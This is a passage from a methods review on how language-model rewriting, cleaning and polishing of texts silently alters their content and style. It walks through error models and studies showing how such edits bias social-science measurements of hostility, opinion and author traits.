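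There is also evidence that pretraining and fine-tuning jointly shape models' preferences. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, compared reward models built on Llama with ones built on Gemma. Asked for the greatest thing ever in one word, the Llama-based models leaned toward words like "freedom" and the Gemma-based ones toward words like "love", even when developers had trained both on the same human preferences. The team traced the difference to the base models. *Is Convergence Inevitable?* (2026) found that fine-tuning could strongly amplify a base model's favourite metaphors but did not create new favourites. Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*, a research team's summary of its study in *Nature*, argues that political institutions shape the training data and, through it, models' output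 in different languages. Attributing models' preferences to "the humans, not the data" is therefore too simple, at least as a general rule.

### A test that would separate the explanations

A better test would give the same survey answers to a base model and its post-trained version, once with a vague instruction and once with one that names the norm, such as "replace names with placeholders and leave everything else exactly as it is, including grammar and swearing". If the edits come mainly from models' tendency to produce likely wording, the base model should make much the same edits as the post-trained version, mostly to rare forms. If they come mainly from post-training, they should appear or increase in the post-trained version. If they come from the vague instruction, they should largely disappear under the specific one.

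Base models don't follow instructions reliably, so both versions would need a few worked examples in the prompt. The examples would have to be chosen carefully, because if every cleaned answer in them were in standard English, the examples themselves would make that the norm.

No published study seems to have done all of this for an editing task. Van Nuenen varied the instruction but not the stage of training, and says that the design can't isolate the cause. Anand and colleagues varied the stage but asked models to continue texts rather than edit them. *Narrative Flattening* studied fiction, but its method of following one family of models through four stages of training would help to show where in post-training an edit first appears. The developers of GPT, Claude and Gemini don't release the base versions of their current models, so outsiders can run the full comparison only on models with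 downloadable weights.

### What "the model's norms" can mean

The phrase "the model's norms" can safely refer to a consistent direction of editing, which researchers can observe. Saying that the model holds a value is a further claim, which would need evidence that the same preference appears across different tasks and wordings and persists when an instruction opposes it.

In the double-negative example, word frequencies alone produce edits in a consistent direction. Contractions in van Nuenen's stories also call for caution in explaining edits. They fell sharply in transcripts of spoken stories but rose slightly in written recollections that were already formal. A pull toward a single, moderately formal style would produce both changes, whereas an aversion to contractions would not produce the rise.

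Qwen 2.5 comes closer to showing something like a held preference. When Bladon and Bent told it to answer as neutrally as possible, 44% of its lean toward China remained on one form of the question and 64% on the other. It also favoured an invented country with a Chinese-sounding name over one with an English-sounding name. But Bladon and Bent say they can't use their measure to distinguish a preference from the conventions of the texts the model learned from. Gorovaia and colleagues similarly warn against reading a political position into a model's choice of language.

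Models may soften hostile answers because they drift toward likely wording or because they tend to avoid insults. A researcher who measures hostility doesn't need to know which, because softened answers lower her scores either way. The cause matters more for predicting what a model will do to a new corpus. A drift toward likely wording should affect any rare form, including harmless regional words, whereas a tendency to avoid insults should leave those words unchanged.

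## How an edited text becomes a wrong measurement

A researcher who scores edited answers for hostility can draw conclusions about the people who gave them only if the scores still reflect how hostile those people were. This condition concerns construct validity, which is how well the evidence supports interpreting a score as a measure of a particular construct, such as hostility.

### Construct validity

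*Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) treats validation as the defence of an interpretation. In its example, scores on a test correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed a psychology exam. That correlation is enough to support using the test to predict sweating. But a psychologist who says the test measures proneness to anxiety has to address other explanations, such as academic ambition. Her case is stronger if the scores also correlate with friends' ratings of how tense the students are, and barely correlate with the students' career aims.

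When a language model transforms an answer before it is scored for hostility, a low score may mean that the respondent was civil or that the model made the answer civil.

Cronbach and Meehl describe checking a measure by comparing groups that ought to differ. Thurstone and Chave, for instance, tested their scale of attitudes toward the Church by comparing church members with people who didn't attend. If the two groups had scored the same, that would have been evidence against the scale. Silent edits could make this check misleading. If a model has removed the difference between two groups from the texts, a team may find no difference and blame a good codebook.

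Current practice offers little protection. Desai and colleagues reviewed 50 measurement tasks and found no reported validation for 8 and only one kind for 28 others. The usual kind was a comparison with human labels, but *Reproducibility is not construct validity* (2026) argues that agreement with human labels doesn't establish that a model's labels measure the intended concept.

### A simple error model

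Suppose a team scores every answer twice with the same codebook, once on the source text and once on the transformed text. A simple equation relates the two scores:

transformed score = source score + c + d·G + e

G is 1 for answers from group A and 0 for answers from group B. The constant c is a shift that affects every answer equally, d is an extra shift for group A, and e is noise that averages zero and is unrelated to anything else in the study. The d term is differential error, meaning error whose size or direction depends on the group, opinion or language variety under study. Source scores also contain errors, since coders disagree, but the equation leaves those errors out to isolate the effect of the edits.

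| | Constant shift (c) | Group shift (d) | Noise (e) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | Moves by c | Moves by d times group A's share of the answers | Right on average |
| Difference between A and B | No change | Moves by d | Right on average, less precise |
| Variance | No change | Can rise or fall | Rises |
| Correlation with another variable | No change | Can move either way | Shrinks toward zero |
| Regression slope, score as outcome | No change | Wrong if the predictor is related to group | Right on average, less precise |
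| Regression slope, score as predictor | No change | Can move either way | Shrinks toward zero |

The constant c distorts claims about levels, such as "one patient in five is hostile". It cancels out of comparisons only if every text went through the same process. If research assistants cleaned last year's answers and a model cleaned this year's, c will look like a fall in hostility between the two years.

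The effect of noise depends on where the score sits in the analysis. Say the team uses hostility to predict how many appointments patients miss. *Sensitivity analysis for random measurement error using regression calibration and simulation-extrapolation* gives the factor by which noise shrinks the slope in a simple linear regression:

variance of the true scores / (variance of the true scores + variance of the noise)

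With a true variance of 1 and a noise variance of 0.25, the factor is 0.8, so a true slope of 0.5 is estimated at about 0.4. If hostility is instead the outcome, as when the team wants to know whether long waits make patients angrier, noise makes the estimated slope less certain but leaves it right on average. The correlation shrinks to about 89% of its true size in both cases, because it is the same whichever variable is the predictor.

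The reassuring result for outcomes holds for continuous scores but fails for yes/no codes, which are very common in text research. *Benchmark Illusion* (Yang and Wang, 2026) simulated 10,000 patient records in which a new drug raised the risk of a side effect, with a true logistic regression coefficient of 1.0. Flipping 15% of the side-effect labels at random lowered the estimate to about 0.62, even though the errors were in the outcome.

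A group shift distorts results in more ways. If group A has less schooling and the model softens its answers more, a regression of hostility on schooling will also be wrong, even though the analysis doesn't include group membership. When hostility is the predictor, controlling for group removes the shift from the slope on hostility but moves the error into the group coefficient, so it doesn't help a team that wants to compare the groups. If each point of hostility adds b missed appointments, the group coefficient will be off by −b·d.

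A model can treat groups differently even if it never sees who wrote an answer. If it softens some insults more readily than others, it will alter more answers from the group that uses those insults. In *Reflection on modern methods*, van Smeden, Lash and Groenwold (2020) argue that a similar problem occurs in epidemiology, where people can report a risk factor with differential error even if they report it before anyone knows who will fall ill. For example, someone with many sick relatives may remember the family history better, and is also more likely to get the disease.

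Researchers often take two measures from the same answers, such as hostility and certainty. If a language model changes "he's obviously a liar" to "he may not have been honest", it lowers both scores. Because these errors occur together, they can create a correlation between the two measures that the source texts don't contain.

Researchers may also use the edited text to sort people into groups, for instance when a linguist groups speakers by how much dialect they use. Standardising the text would put some dialect speakers in the wrong group. *Who Gets Counted?* (2026) describes the effect of such errors when models guess people's demographic group from their names. Each predicted group contains members of other groups, so its average moves toward theirs and the differences shrink, though with more than two groups a gap can also grow.

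The equation is too simple in at least one way. Noise unrelated to the source score always adds variance, but softening may well reduce it, because it acts mainly on the most hostile answers. If a model halved every hostility score exactly, the variance would fall to a quarter, which would badly distort a study of how polarised opinions are. Correlations would stay the same, but a regression slope would halve if hostility were the outcome and double if it were the predictor.

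### Two groups and one kind of edit

Suppose 20% of the answers from group A and 10% of those from group B contain hostile wording. The table compares a model that softens half of the hostile answers in each group with one that softens half in A but only a fifth in B. All the rates are invented.

| | Group A | Group B | Gap | Ratio | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source texts | 20% | 10% | 10 points | 2.00 | 2.25 |
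| Half softened in both | 10% | 5% | 5 points | 2.00 | 2.11 |
| Half softened in A, a fifth in B | 10% | 8% | 2 points | 1.25 | 1.28 |

When the model softens hostile answers at the same rate in both groups, group A still looks twice as hostile. But the gap in percentage points halves, because a larger share of group A's answers were hostile to begin with. In the equation, with scores in percentage points, c and d are both −5. An editing rule that treats every hostile answer alike can therefore still produce differential error, and whether this matters depends on whether the team reports a ratio or a difference. The odds ratio, which logistic regression estimates, changes little.

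Unequal softening damages all three comparisons. With 500 people in each group, the source texts would give a gap of 10 points (95% confidence interval roughly 6 to 14). The transformed texts would give a gap of 2 points (about −1.5 to 5.5), so the team would probably report no clear difference. With 50,000 people in each group, the interval for the transformed texts would narrow to about 1.6 to 2.4 points, and the team would confidently report a gap a fifth of its true size. Van Smeden and colleagues make the general point that a larger sample brings the estimate closer to the value a faulty measure produces on average, which need not be the true one.

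The same edits can also create a false difference between groups. If 10% of the answers in each group were hostile, and the model softened half of those in group A but only a fifth in group B, the edited text would contain 5% and 8% hostile answers, and group A would look more polite.

A check on overall accuracy would miss most of this. If the groups are the same size, the hostility codes from the source and transformed texts agree for 94% of answers despite the unequal edits. Yang and Wang found the same thing in their simulation. One artificial annotator missed 25% of the side effects among patients on the new drug and 1% among the others. Its labels were 93.6% accurate, well above the random annotator's 85%, but the estimated effect fell to 0.37. Another annotator missed 3% among patients on the new drug and 30% among the others. It was 93.8% accurate, and the estimate rose to 1.43.

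### The same edit in different studies

The values of c, d and e in the equation depend on the construct being measured. In the invented answer about politicians, rewriting it in standard grammar hardly affected a study of trust but ruined one of dialect. The effect of softening also depends on the construct. Suppose a patient writes, "That receptionist's a stuck-up cow and I waited four hours," and the model returns, "The receptionist was unfriendly and I waited four hours." A study that counts what patients complain about would code both versions as complaints about staff and waiting times. For that measure, c, d and e are all zero, even if the model softens one group's answers far more than another's.

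Editing the insult out of this answer would remove some of the evidence needed for a study of hostility and nearly all of the evidence needed for a study of politeness.

Edits can also distort topic counts. If "They left my dad to die in a corridor" becomes "My dad's care was inadequate", the answer is no longer counted as a complaint about a death. A coder who reads the whole answer can recognise a topic after its wording has changed, but a keyword search may miss it.

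Whether an edited corpus is valid depends on what it is used for. A team can check its cleaned answers only for topic counts, find no problem and publish them, and another researcher can then use them to study politeness. Even within a single paper, checks on one measure don't carry over to another. Desai and colleagues describe a study in which a model labelled news headlines for four concepts, and the researchers validated only the labels for the concept most central to their question.

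### Errors tied to the speaker: the Rohingya interviews

The closest evidence that model errors change researchers' conclusions comes from labelling. An early example is *Using Large Language Models for Qualitative Analysis can Introduce Serious Bias* (Ashwin, Chhabra and Rao, 2023). It uses 2,407 open-ended interviews from Cox's Bazar, Bangladesh, in which Rohingya refugees and their Bangladeshi hosts talked about their hopes for their eldest child. Trained sociologists had coded 789 of the interviews by hand. Some of the codes drew subtle distinctions, such as between an ambition (wanting the child to become a doctor) and an aspiration (wanting the child to live with dignity).

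The team had ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) and two versions of Meta's Llama 2 apply 19 of the codes, with detailed instructions and four worked examples for each. They also trained small classifiers on part of the hand-coded data. ChatGPT's labels were 90.9% accurate, and the small classifiers' labels were 96.9% accurate.

The team then tested whether the errors were related to the speaker's traits, such as refugee status, gender and education. They found a relationship in one of 19 codes for the small classifiers, and strong evidence of one in many codes for the language models.

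These errors changed the results. Secular aspirations appeared about 1.2 times as often as religious ones in the sociologists' coding, but about three times as often in ChatGPT's. In the sociologists' labels, refugees were significantly more likely than hosts to express low educational ambitions for their child. With ChatGPT's labels, that difference disappeared, and parents instead seemed to have low ambitions more often if the eldest child was a boy. The hand-coded data did not support this new finding, and a larger sample labelled by the small classifiers weakly suggested the opposite.

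GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 are now very old, so their error rates are mainly of historical interest. Ashwin and colleagues suspected that the problem would persist in better models, but they couldn't test that. The models also worked from machine translations into English, which could themselves contain silent edits. Any softening by the translation software would have looked like a labelling error if the sociologists coded the Bengali, and would have gone unnoticed if they coded the English.

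Model errors don't always differ between groups. *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (2026) looked for such differences in three datasets, and none of its 21 tests remained significant after correction for multiple testing. In the dataset with the largest gap, the model disagreed with 38% of the labels from Black raters and with 23% to 30% of those from other groups. These were groups of raters, though, and a model that matches all raters about equally well could still handle some authors' writing worse than others'.

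### How often wrong labels change a conclusion

Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, measured the problem on a much larger scale. They define "LLM hacking" as reaching a wrong conclusion because of how a researcher sets up the model, whether by accident or on purpose. They took 37 labelling tasks from published social science, including ideology, politeness and hate speech, and collected 13 million labels from 18 models, with several prompts for each task.

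They then tested 2,361 hypotheses of the kind a researcher might have, for example that British Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing economic statements than Labour ones. For each one, they ran one logistic regression on the human labels and another on a model's labels, and compared the results.

GPT-4o did best. When the human labels showed no significant difference, GPT-4o's labels showed one 26% of the time. When the human labels did show a significant difference, GPT-4o's labels showed none 32% of the time and one in the opposite direction 4% of the time. Baumann and colleagues add the three rates and divide by two, which gives an overall risk of 31%. For the smallest models the risk was about 50%, close to the 53% for labels assigned at random. Even when GPT-4o's labels led to a significant result in the right direction, the effect size was off by 41% on average.

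The risk ranged from about 5% for detecting humour to more than 65% for some models on ideology and framing. Even a model that scored 96% on F1, a standard measure of labelling performance, led to wrong conclusions for 16% of the hypotheses in one task. For several models and tasks, the labels did more harm than random errors would have at the same F1 score, which suggests the errors were systematic.

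The 31% figure has several limitations. Baumann and colleagues count a change from p = 0.04 to p = 0.06 as a wrong conclusion, although the two results are nearly the same, and errors were most common near the 0.05 threshold. They also treat the human labels as correct, after removing texts on which the annotators disagreed. About half of the hypotheses compared texts that contained a keyword with texts that didn't, rather than groups of people. GPT-4o is far behind current models, though in this study the gains from larger models diminished well before the risk approached zero.

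Yang and Wang avoid the threshold problem by comparing the sizes of estimated effects. They rescored children's essays from a trial of a literacy programme in 30 American schools. The human graders' scores had given an effect of 0.44. Scores from eight language models gave effects between 0.19 and 0.35, all positive but too small. The model whose scores correlated best with the human scores did not give the closest estimate of the effect.

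### From labels to edited texts

All of these studies concern labels, and none tested whether rewriting a text changes a conclusion. The 31% is therefore not an estimate of the risk of translating or cleaning answers with a model.

The arithmetic of labelling errors also applies to editing errors. If an angry answer gets a hostility score of 1 instead of 3, a regression gives the same result whether a model mislabelled the answer or a careful human coder scored a softened version of it. The labelling studies also seem to show that a model's errors can depend on who is speaking, even when its average accuracy is high. Only a comparison of source and transformed texts can show whether editing errors follow the same pattern.

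The rates could be lower for editing, because an editing model may leave most answers alone, unlike a labelling model, which has to label every text. Many of the edits also won't affect the measure. But a team that cleans its texts with one model and labels them with another has two sources of error and more ways to get a result it likes. Baumann and colleagues found that for 94% of the hypotheses with no significant difference in the human labels, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a significant difference. Choosing a cleaning prompt as well would multiply the combinations.

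Errors introduced by edits are also harder to correct than errors in labels. A team that distrusts its labels can have people code a sample of the answers and use those codes to correct the estimates statistically. But if those people read the edited texts, their codes will contain the errors that the edits introduced.

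## Correcting and polishing written texts

Researchers often want typed answers, essays or posts tidied before anyone codes them. Even a harmless-sounding request, such as "fix the grammar" or "make this clearer", can lead a language model to change what the text claims, including how sure the writer sounds. The edit can also change what the text reveals about its author, such as age, schooling or native language.

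Both kinds of change appeared in the invented answer about politicians. Replacing "Them politicians" with "Those politicians" removed a clue to who was speaking, while replacing "all" with "many" weakened the accusation.

### Changes to what a text claims

The most useful experiment on claims includes a record of how people revised the same texts. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) used 86 essays for or against self-driving cars that university students wrote in 2021, before ChatGPT. Each student received an expert's comments on a first draft and then wrote a second. The team asked GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Haiku to revise the first drafts in five ways: make general revisions, make minimal revisions, correct only the grammar, finish the essay from its first paragraph, and expand it. For the main results, the models also received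 the expert's comments.

To measure changes in meaning, the team converted each draft into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar content. The students' own revisions shifted the embeddings slightly and in varied directions. The models' revisions shifted them further and mostly in the same direction, into a region that contained no human essays.

Even the models' "minimal" revisions were extensive. They used 40% to 87% more adjectives and 31% to 56% fewer pronouns than the first drafts, whereas the students typically changed their use of any word class by less than 5%. The models also changed the vocabulary more. On a scale where 0 means two texts use the same words equally often, the students' second drafts mostly differed from their first by 0.2 to 0.3, while the models' minimal revisions differed by an average of 0.57 to 0.62.

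These figures come from the prompt "Rewrite this essay and keep to a similar word count", and a model that rewords every sentence has followed that instruction. They would be alarming if the models had been told to make minimal edits, but they show how models respond to a request for a rewrite and provide little evidence about light correction.

The grammar prompt, "Revise this essay for grammar", is a better test, but the expert's comments complicate the result. In one of the embeddings the team used, the three models shifted the essays by only 0.010 to 0.013 without the comments, but about three times as far with them (0.033 for Gemini and 0.042 for GPT-5-mini). The comments dealt with claims, evidence and reasoning as well as wording, so they conflicted with the prompt, and the models presumably acted on both. In another embedding, GPT-5-mini shifted the essays by 0.051 when asked to revise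 for grammar without the comments, and by 0.240 when asked to rewrite the essays.

Abdulhai and colleagues conclude that models significantly alter the meaning of a text even when asked only to correct its grammar. Their results support the weaker claim that a plain request to correct grammar changes the content far less than a request to rewrite, and that much of the change they stress appears only when the model also has an expert's suggestions to follow.

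Still, a small average shift can hide a serious change in a single essay. One student concluded that the perks of self-driving cars "do not outweigh the persistent cons" and that "perhaps" America was not ready for them. Claude Haiku, asked to revise the essay for grammar, wrote that "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits" and that America was not ready until it could introduce the cars efficiently. The edit reversed the comparison, dropped "perhaps" and turned an objection into a question of timing. It also made the argument incoherent, since a country has less reason to wait if the benefits are at least as large as the drawbacks. A coder rating attitudes toward self-driving cars would probably move this writer from opposed to cautiously in favour. The model also added a remark about production costs, which correcting the grammar did not require and which may have come from the expert's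 comments.

Other changes were subtler. A student mentioned the death of a woman "at the hands of a self-driving Uber". GPT-5-mini, asked for a general revision, changed this to a "fatal Arizona collision involving an autonomous Uber". The revision still reports a death, but it no longer mentions the woman or suggests that the car was to blame. The model also cut the student's summary of the arguments against self-driving cars, although the student had said that both sides made valid points.

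Abdulhai and colleagues write that models frequently change a writer's conclusion, but they support this with examples rather than a count, so the rate is unknown. All the essays were about self-driving cars, and in the examples the models' edits favour them. This could reflect a bias towards new technology, a general tendency towards optimistic text or something specific to this debate. Essays on nuclear power or immigration would help to distinguish these explanations.

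The study's most striking number comes from a separate experiment in which 100 people wrote an essay on whether money leads to happiness, and 55 of them could use GPT-4o-mini however they liked. The share of neutral essays was 69% higher among those who relied on it heavily than among people without access. Because the model wrote much of the text, this result is relevant to respondents' own use of models rather than to editing. It is also weaker evidence of influence than it seems. Access was assigned at random, but participants chose how much to use the model, and those with no firm view about money may have been more willing to let it write for them.

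Newer models also change what people say about their own lives. In van Nuenen's experiment with 300 personal stories, models asked to improve a story used fewer causal words such as "because" and "therefore", more abstract nouns such as "realization", and more phrases such as "looking back". The narrators seemed to have already made sense of what happened to them. Such edits would mislead a psychologist who studies how people explain a divorce or an illness. Telling the models to preserve the author's voice removed about three quarters of the increase in abstract nouns, but the causal words still declined.

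In one of these stories, Claude Sonnet 4.6 added a denial of pride despite that instruction. The narrator had messaged a stranger who had changed their online name to "disgusting trash", and felt purely happy at having improved someone's day. The model described the feeling as "Not proud, not accomplished", only quietly happy. The narrator had not mentioned pride, but anyone coding the edited story for it would find an explicit denial.

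### More emotional or more neutral?

Researchers studying hostility or political anger would benefit from knowing whether polishing generally makes a text's tone calmer. The results of the two most relevant experiments seem to conflict.

Huber and Niklaus (2025), in *CLEAR*, applied 57 measures to argumentative texts that models had tried to improve, including the same student essays on self-driving cars. Their detailed results are for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. They scored each text's polarity from −1 (negative) to +1 (positive), and the average fell from 0.132 to 0.114. The score dropped by more than a fifth of its original value in 46% of the texts and rose by more than a fifth in 27%. Since the source texts were mildly positive on average, they describe this as a drift toward a neutral tone. However, when a score is near zero, a change of a fifth may be too small for a reader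 to notice, and this may apply to many of the texts. In a set of very short German arguments, the tone instead became much more positive.

Abdulhai and colleagues found that language models made the language of texts more emotional. Their general revisions contained 37% to 54% more positive words and 24% to 38% more negative words than the first drafts, counted using a standard list of emotion words.

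Both results can be true because the studies measured different things. Abdulhai and colleagues counted how many emotional words a text contains, and Huber and Niklaus measured the balance between positive and negative. For example, if a text goes from six positive and three negative words per hundred to seven and five, it becomes more emotional, but its balance becomes less positive.

However, this can't fully explain the disagreement. In Abdulhai and colleagues' study, positive words generally increased by a larger percentage than negative words, so any essay that began with more positive than negative words should have ended up with a more positive balance. The rest of the disagreement could come from differences in the two studies' models, instructions or ways of scoring sentiment.

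Van Nuenen's results are closer to those of Abdulhai and colleagues. The three newer models increased the share of emotion words in the personal stories by 14%, and the instruction to preserve the author's voice cut this increase by about half.

Researchers can't assume that polishing makes texts calmer. Two teams could give the same essays to the same model and reach opposite conclusions if one counted emotion words and the other used a polarity score. These averages are also weak evidence of how models edit insults, which they may treat quite differently from ordinary emotional vocabulary.

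### Homogenisation

A model can push many texts in the same direction without making them more alike. If it added two commas to every answer, the answers would differ from one another as much as before. Homogenisation is a fall in the variation between texts, which would happen if the model instead added commas to answers with few and removed them from answers with many. A uniform shift doesn't affect comparisons between groups, but homogenisation narrows the gaps that researchers want to measure.

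The largest study of the subject is *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues, 2025; published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2026). In one experiment, GPT-3.5, Llama 3 70B and Gemini Pro rewrote 1,000 Reddit stories and 1,000 abstracts of computer science papers, all from before ChatGPT. One instruction asked only for a rephrasing. Another asked for the best syntax and grammar "and other revisions that are necessary", which gave the models a good deal of freedom.

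The team then gave each text a complexity score, which averaged five features such as the variety of its vocabulary and the distance between grammatically linked words. Three models, two instructions and two kinds of text gave 12 comparisons. In 11 of them the texts became more alike in complexity, with the variance of the scores falling by 16% to 51%, and 10 of those falls were statistically significant. The exception was Llama 3 correcting the abstracts, where the variance rose by 23%, though that rise could be due to chance.

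The rewrites nevertheless looked faithful by the usual check, embedding similarity. Across all the datasets, models and instructions, 87% of them scored above 0.95 against their source, where 1 is the maximum. Sourati and colleagues take this to mean that the core content survived, and four of them reached the same conclusion after reading 20 pairs of Reddit stories. Most of the content probably survived, but these scores largely reflect a text's subject and can stay high even when a claim is reversed, as one was in the self-driving essay.

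Van Nuenen found a similar narrowing with models newer than GPT-3.5 and Llama 3. Claude Sonnet 4.6 reduced the variance of 78% of the 58 style features, Gemini 3.1 Pro of 74% and GPT-5.4 of 60%. The result for GPT-5.4 is fairly weak, since random changes would reduce the variance of about half the features.

For Claude, the median reduction in variance was 26%. If that reduction were even across texts, a gap between two groups would shrink by about 14%, because the standard deviation is the square root of the variance. But the reduction is probably uneven, since transcripts of spoken stories changed more in van Nuenen's experiment than written recollections that were already formal. Rewriting therefore probably affects people most when their language is furthest from the style the models produce.

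### Traces of the author

Psychologists and sociolinguists study people's traits through their wording. Extraverts, for example, tend to use more social words. Sourati and colleagues tested whether such patterns survive rewriting, using texts whose writers' traits were known from other sources. For age, gender and party, they used speeches by 710 members of the United States Congress. The personality data came from students who had written freely about their thoughts, the empathy data from paid online workers, and the data on moral values from Facebook users.

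The team trained classifiers to predict each trait from the source texts, then applied the same classifiers to the rewritten versions. They measured performance with F1, which combines two rates. Precision is the share of texts given a label that deserve it, and recall is the share of texts deserving the label that get it:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose a classifier sorts 50 Republicans and 50 Democrats, and labels 60 people Republican, 40 of them correctly. Its precision for Republicans is 0.67 (40/60), its recall is 0.80 (40/50), and its F1 is 0.73. The same calculation for Democrats gives an F1 of 0.67. Averaging the two F1 scores, as Sourati and colleagues did, gives 0.70. Because precision and recall both count, a classifier can't get a high score by calling everyone a Republican.

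On average, F1 was about 0.06 lower on the rewritten texts. The classifiers weren't very good to begin with, so even a small drop can remove much of their advantage over guessing. The last column of the table, calculated from the other three, shows how much of that advantage each classifier lost.

| Trait | Source texts | Rewritten texts | Guessing | Advantage lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age group | 0.351 | 0.260 | 0.244 | 85% |
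| Moral values | 0.640 | 0.578 | 0.521 | 52% |
| Empathy | 0.657 | 0.603 | 0.541 | 47% |
| Party | 0.664 | 0.591 | 0.490 | 42% |
| Personality | 0.658 | 0.602 | 0.514 | 39% |
| Gender | 0.694 | 0.623 | 0.495 | 36% |

By this measure, the classifiers lost between a third and a half of their ability to detect most traits, and nearly all of their ability to detect age. These figures may be somewhat too high, because Sourati and colleagues kept only classifiers that beat guessing on the source texts. Some of those probably did so partly by luck that didn't carry over to the rewritten versions.

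After GPT-3.5 had rewritten the speeches, the classifiers labelled many Republicans as Democrats but much less often made the opposite error. They also tended to mislabel authors as older, male, less empathetic and more concerned with morality. Sourati and colleagues conclude that rewriting moves texts toward the style of older, politically liberal men.

The data do not fully support the label "liberal". The speeches run from the 1870s to the 2010s, and the Democratic Party of 1890 was not liberal in the modern sense. A classifier trained on speeches from such different periods may partly have learned the vocabulary of each period. If so, a model that modernised the wording of old speeches could change the party the classifier assigns to them without changing their political content.

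### Lost information or a mismatched classifier

A more general problem with the F1 results is that the classifiers learned only from source texts. They may fail on rewritten texts because the language model removed the evidence of a trait, or because it left the evidence in a form that the classifiers never learned to recognise.

If younger people use more contractions and also write more about school, a classifier trained on source texts might rely mainly on the contractions. A model that expands every contraction would then cause the classifier to label nearly everyone as older. But a new classifier trained on the edited texts could still use the references to school to tell the age groups apart. The old classifier's F1 would therefore drop both because the edits removed information and because the classifier never learned to use the information that remains.

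The change from Republican to Democrat could arise in the same way. Suppose the classifier scores each speech and labels anything above zero Republican. If a model's polished vocabulary lowers every score by 2, all the speeches that scored between 0 and 2 switch from Republican to Democrat, and none switch the other way. The gap between the parties' average scores is unchanged, because both shifted by the same amount. In the error model, this is a constant shift, c, which the cut-off turns into an error that affects only one party.

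A direct test, which Sourati and colleagues did not run, would be to train a second set of classifiers on rewritten texts and apply them to other rewritten texts. If F1 recovered, the problem would be a mismatch between training and test texts. If it stayed low, the information would be lost, at least to that kind of classifier.

A researcher who applies a ready-made classifier to a polished corpus will get wrong answers whichever explanation is right, because such classifiers are mostly trained on human writing. Training her own classifier on the polished corpus avoids this problem unless polishing has removed information.

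Sourati and colleagues also ran an analysis that doesn't depend on trained classifiers. They counted words from standard dictionaries and checked whether known links between word use and traits survived the rewriting. They report that many of these links were erased. The numbers are less dramatic:

| Link | Source texts | Rewritten texts | Reported as |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extraversion and pronouns (r) | 0.064 | 0.055 | Weakened |
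| Loyalty and words about friends (r) | 0.075 | 0.060 | Weakened |
| Age and words about the future (r) | −0.090 | −0.037 | Weakened |
| Gender and negative emotion words (d) | −0.25 | −0.09 | Largely erased |
| Neuroticism and negative emotion words (r) | 0.190 | 0.199 | Persisted |
| Purity and words about religion (r) | 0.206 | 0.211 | Persisted |

Here r is a correlation and d is the difference between men and women in standard deviations. The link between extraversion and pronouns went from just statistically significant before the rewriting to just short of significance afterward, and the study's summary table marks it with a cross. But the correlation fell by only 0.009, well within the sampling error of either figure. To show that rewriting weakened the link, the team would have to test the difference between the two correlations.

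The 95% confidence interval published for loyalty may be a copying error. It runs from −0.005 to 0.115, exactly the same as the one for extraversion, whereas a correlation of 0.060 across the 3,641 texts in this analysis should have an interval of about 0.03 to 0.09. That range is clearly above zero, so if the published interval is an error, the link with loyalty survived too.

The gender result looks more like a real loss, since the difference between men and women shrank by almost two thirds. The link between age and words about the future weakened by more than half, but the estimate is imprecise because there were only 710 speakers. The two strongest links in the table didn't weaken. This pattern fits the study's own conclusion of selective damage better than the claim that many links were "washed away".

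### Newer tests of the same question

No study seems to have repeated the trait predictions with current models, but several from 2026 tested related losses. Van Nuenen tested whether a rewritten story could still be matched by style alone to its source among 300 stories. The closest match was the correct source for 14.3% of rewrites by GPT-5.4, 1.7% by Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 1.0% by Gemini 3.1 Pro. The last two rates are not far above the 0.3% expected from chance.

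A shift common to all the stories could also explain part of this result. If a model moves every story the same distance in the same direction, each rewrite can end up closest to someone else's source even though the stories still differ from one another in the same ways. Subtracting the average shift before matching rewrites to sources would show how many of the failed matches it causes. The reduced variance in the same experiment is better evidence that some individuality was lost.

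Malik and Awan (2026), in *The Assistant Erased You*, studied whether software could still identify a text's author after a language model had rewritten it. They trained two attribution systems on each author's source texts. One used short sequences of letters and words, and the other, LUAR, was a neural network built to recognise authors. They then had a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, rewrite other messages by the same people for clarity and professionalism.

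| LUAR's accuracy | Chance | Source texts | Rewritten texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal blogs (50 authors) | 2% | 81.5% | 15.0% |
| Work emails (20 authors) | 5% | 71.3% | 18.8% |
| News articles (25 authors) | 4% | 71.0% | 70.0% |

LUAR's accuracy on news hardly fell because each journalist covered a particular subject, which LUAR could use to identify the author. The simpler system's accuracy fell by 10 points even on news. Larger commercial models had a similar effect on the blogs. GPT-4o-mini lowered LUAR's accuracy by 58.5 points and a Gemini Flash model lowered it by 60.5, so the small size of the main model doesn't explain the result.

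These systems had also learned only from source texts, so mismatch could again account for part of the loss. However, two further results from Malik and Awan suggest that rewriting also removed some information about authors, though they don't show how much. With eight source messages per person, LUAR identified all of 20 bloggers, but with rewritten messages its accuracy levelled off at around 50%, however many it had. If rewriting had only added random noise to each message, pooling the messages should have averaged most of it away, so the change must be systematic. The rewritten texts were also harder to tell apart from one another, which a uniform shift wouldn't cause.

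Identifying an individual is also different from studying a group. A person's comma habits can help identify her even if they don't indicate her age or politics. The loss of 66.5 points on the blogs is therefore not an estimate of what a sociologist would lose when comparing age groups.

In *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?*, Utami and Sasano (2026) trained classifiers to predict authors' native languages from the English abstracts of their research papers. They covered American and British English and six other languages, and tested the classifiers on 1,200 computational linguistics abstracts from three periods. They had to estimate each author's native language from names and affiliations, so some labels may be wrong.

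The accuracy of Utami and Sasano's best classifier fell from 73% for papers up to 2015 to 63% for papers from 2023 to 2025. Most of the fall had already appeared in papers from 2016 to 2022, before ChatGPT, when automatic translation improved greatly. The later fall was small enough to be due to chance. But when they had recent language models rewrite the abstracts, accuracy fell by more than it had between the first and last periods.

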